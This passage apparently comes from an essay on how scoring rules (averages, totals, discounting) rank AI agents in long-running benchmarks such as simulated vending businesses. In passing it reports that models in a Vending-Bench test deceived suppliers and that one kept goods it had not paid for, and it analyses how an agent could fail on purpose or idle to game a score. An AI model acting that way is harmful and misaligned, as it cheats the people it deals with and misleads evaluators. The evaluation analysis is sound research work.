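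Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prevent this by making the change in complexity depend on the size of the score. After a score of 1, the complexity is 1.5 times as high. To undo this in one round, the agent needs a score R for which

1.5 × (1 + R/2) = 1

which gives R = −2/3. The two scores then average only 1/6.

A more careful cheat can score somewhat higher, because each complete failure (a score of −1) halves the complexity. Five perfect scores and three complete failures average 0.25 and multiply the complexity by 1.5⁵/2³, or about 0.95. The highest average possible without increasing the complexity is about 0.26, from a mix of about 63% perfect scores and 37% complete failures.

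That may still be more than the agent would get without failing on purpose. If it has mastered the easy environments but scores 0 in harder ones, the formula leaves it among the harder ones, and its average sinks toward 0. So the formula penalizes deliberate failure, but the agent can sometimes still gain from it. The ban on repeating environments also helps, because the agent eventually runs out of easy ones.

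### Businesses scored by their final balance

Many current tests of long-running AI agents use simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates prices, restocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. The only score is the final bank balance. If we treat each day's change in the balance as a reward, the final balance is $500 plus the sum of the rewards.

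A model that avoids bankruptcy runs for the full year, so ranking such models by total or by average gives the same order. GPT-6 Astra leads with a mean balance of $15,515 over five runs, a gain of about $41 a day. Claude Opus 5 has $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) added GPT-6 Sol, with $14,428. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate in its summary *Vending-Bench 2* that a good human strategy could make about $63,000.

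The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse, so their average probably describes their recent performance fairly too. But the balance doesn't show how a model made its money. All three models in the September test deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

Unsold stock counts for nothing in the final balance, so a model should stop restocking as the year ends. Other benchmarks avoid this. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a model 20 vending machines and 40,000 yuan, and scores its net assets after 180 simulated days, counting unexpired stock at cost. But this means a model loses little by buying stock it won't sell. In one run, Kimi K3 had 2,158 unexpired units of a product that hadn't sold for weeks, and on day 169 it ordered 80 more. The new units would keep for at least 30 days after delivery, so any left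 at the end would still count at cost, and the order would lower the score only by a little warehouse rent.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has an agent run an online store for a year. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the agent receives its final net assets. With only one nonzero reward, the average, the discounted sum and the halved running total each multiply that reward by a fixed weight, so they rank runs of equal length identically. The scoring rules agree only because the rewards contain no information about when the store made its money.

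### When performance declines during the run

A final total can look good even if the agent has been doing worse for months. In *AutoVend*, GPT-6.1 Sol finished with about 309,000 yuan, compared with 211,000 for a simple rule-based program and between 92,000 and 148,000 for the other four models. Shi, Li and colleagues also compared daily growth in net assets on days 16 to 45 with growth on days 136 to 165. Each of the five models had lower average growth in the later period, and growth was lower in 13 of the 15 runs.

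Several models had meanwhile improved at particular tasks, such as avoiding waste. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made more gross profit in the later period, but extra spending on storage and visits to the machines used up most of it. The comparison shows a change that can't be seen in the final total, but it doesn't prove that the models had become worse managers, because weather, holidays and the stock they had built up also affect growth.

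*MerchantBench* supplements net assets with a measure of activity. For every 30-day period, it calculates the share of decision windows in which the agent used at least one tool, and it reports the lowest share. Qwen3.7-Max, running on the Hermes agent framework, made the most money of any model, about 59,500 yuan, but in its least active 30 days it used a tool in only 22% of its windows. GPT-5.6 Sol, on a simpler framework, made only 40,900 yuan, though its lowest share averaged at least 99%. Three people with no experience of online selling averaged 217,600 yuan and were active in every window. The activity measure can detect an agent that has stopped working, but it doesn't measure the quality of the work.

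In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), the agent's goal is also to have as much money as possible at the end of a year. The benchmark scores six abilities separately, including learning over the long run. None of these benchmarks discounts rewards in its main score.

### One run under several rules

We can compare the rules on published results from the original version of *Vending-Bench*. Backlund and Petersson (2025) ended each run after 2,000 messages rather than after a fixed number of days, so the runs had different lengths. They scored net worth, including unsold stock, and reported when sales stopped, both in days and as a percentage of the run. Dividing the days by the percentage gives a rough length for each model's runs.

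| | Mean final net worth | Approximate length | Average gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | 124 days | $14 |
| o3-mini | $907 | 107 days | $3.80 |
| Human | $844 | 67 days | $5.14 |

o3-mini beats the human on the total but loses on the average. This doesn't depend on the estimate of 107 days. o3-mini's sales lasted 86 days on average, and even if its runs had ended at that point, it would have gained only $4.73 a day. The human result comes from one person in a single five-hour session, though, so it shows how the rules can disagree better than it shows who is the better manager.

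o3-mini's net worth climbed at first, then leveled off and finally fell, because the model had stopped selling anything but still had to pay the $2 fee. We can approximate its average run as 86 days with a steady gain of $5.22, followed by 21 days with a loss of $2. This gives the published mean of $907. The scores below are in dollars per day, with each weighted sum divided by the sum of its weights.

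| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Average | $3.80 |
| Backward discounting by 0.99 | $3.13 |
| Backward discounting by 0.9 | −$1.21 |
| Halved running total | −$2.00 |

The average correctly shows that the business made money over the whole run, while the halved score correctly shows that it is now paying the daily fee and earning nothing. With a factor of 0.99, the score has barely changed after three weeks without a sale. The real runs varied much more than this smooth version, and o3-mini never sold anything in at least one of the five.

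Discounting also undervalues early profits when an agent runs a business. The agent can spend those profits on more stock, so some of its later profits exist only because of them. A score that gives most of its weight to the final days counts the later sales but hardly counts the early profits that paid for the stock.

### When doing nothing would win

A total can also favor an agent that hardly acts. In December 2026, Andon Labs had three models run five real businesses each for its *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000 and that Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit. All 15 businesses lost money, so a model that spent nothing would have ranked first.

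| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, because it spent the least. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three. Dividing by the length of the run wouldn't change the ranking, since every business ran for 77 hours. Dividing by the number of actions could be worse, because an agent with a negative total can improve its average by taking extra actions that cost nothing and achieve nothing.

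Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar trial in which seven models each got $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue. Almost all chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Sleeping protects the balance, but the trial doesn't show that the models slept for that reason.

### Scoring only the end of training

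Scoring only the last 10,000 steps, as *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* mostly does, can hide an earlier period of good performance. In one task, a robot arm must reach a target that moves every 50 steps. In half of its runs, the algorithm DDPG learned to do this fairly well and then failed catastrophically. Its mean score over the final window was lower than that of an agent acting at random. An average over all 3 million steps would have included the period when it worked.

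An average over a recent window, like any other average, can't distinguish between two ways of earning the same reward. In the study, the algorithm SAC learned to make a simulated humanoid walk, with a reset after each fall. The robot fell about 215 times in 10,000 steps when the penalty per fall was 1, and about twice when it was 100. Excluding the penalties, its average reward was almost the same, at 7.64 and 7.61 respectively.
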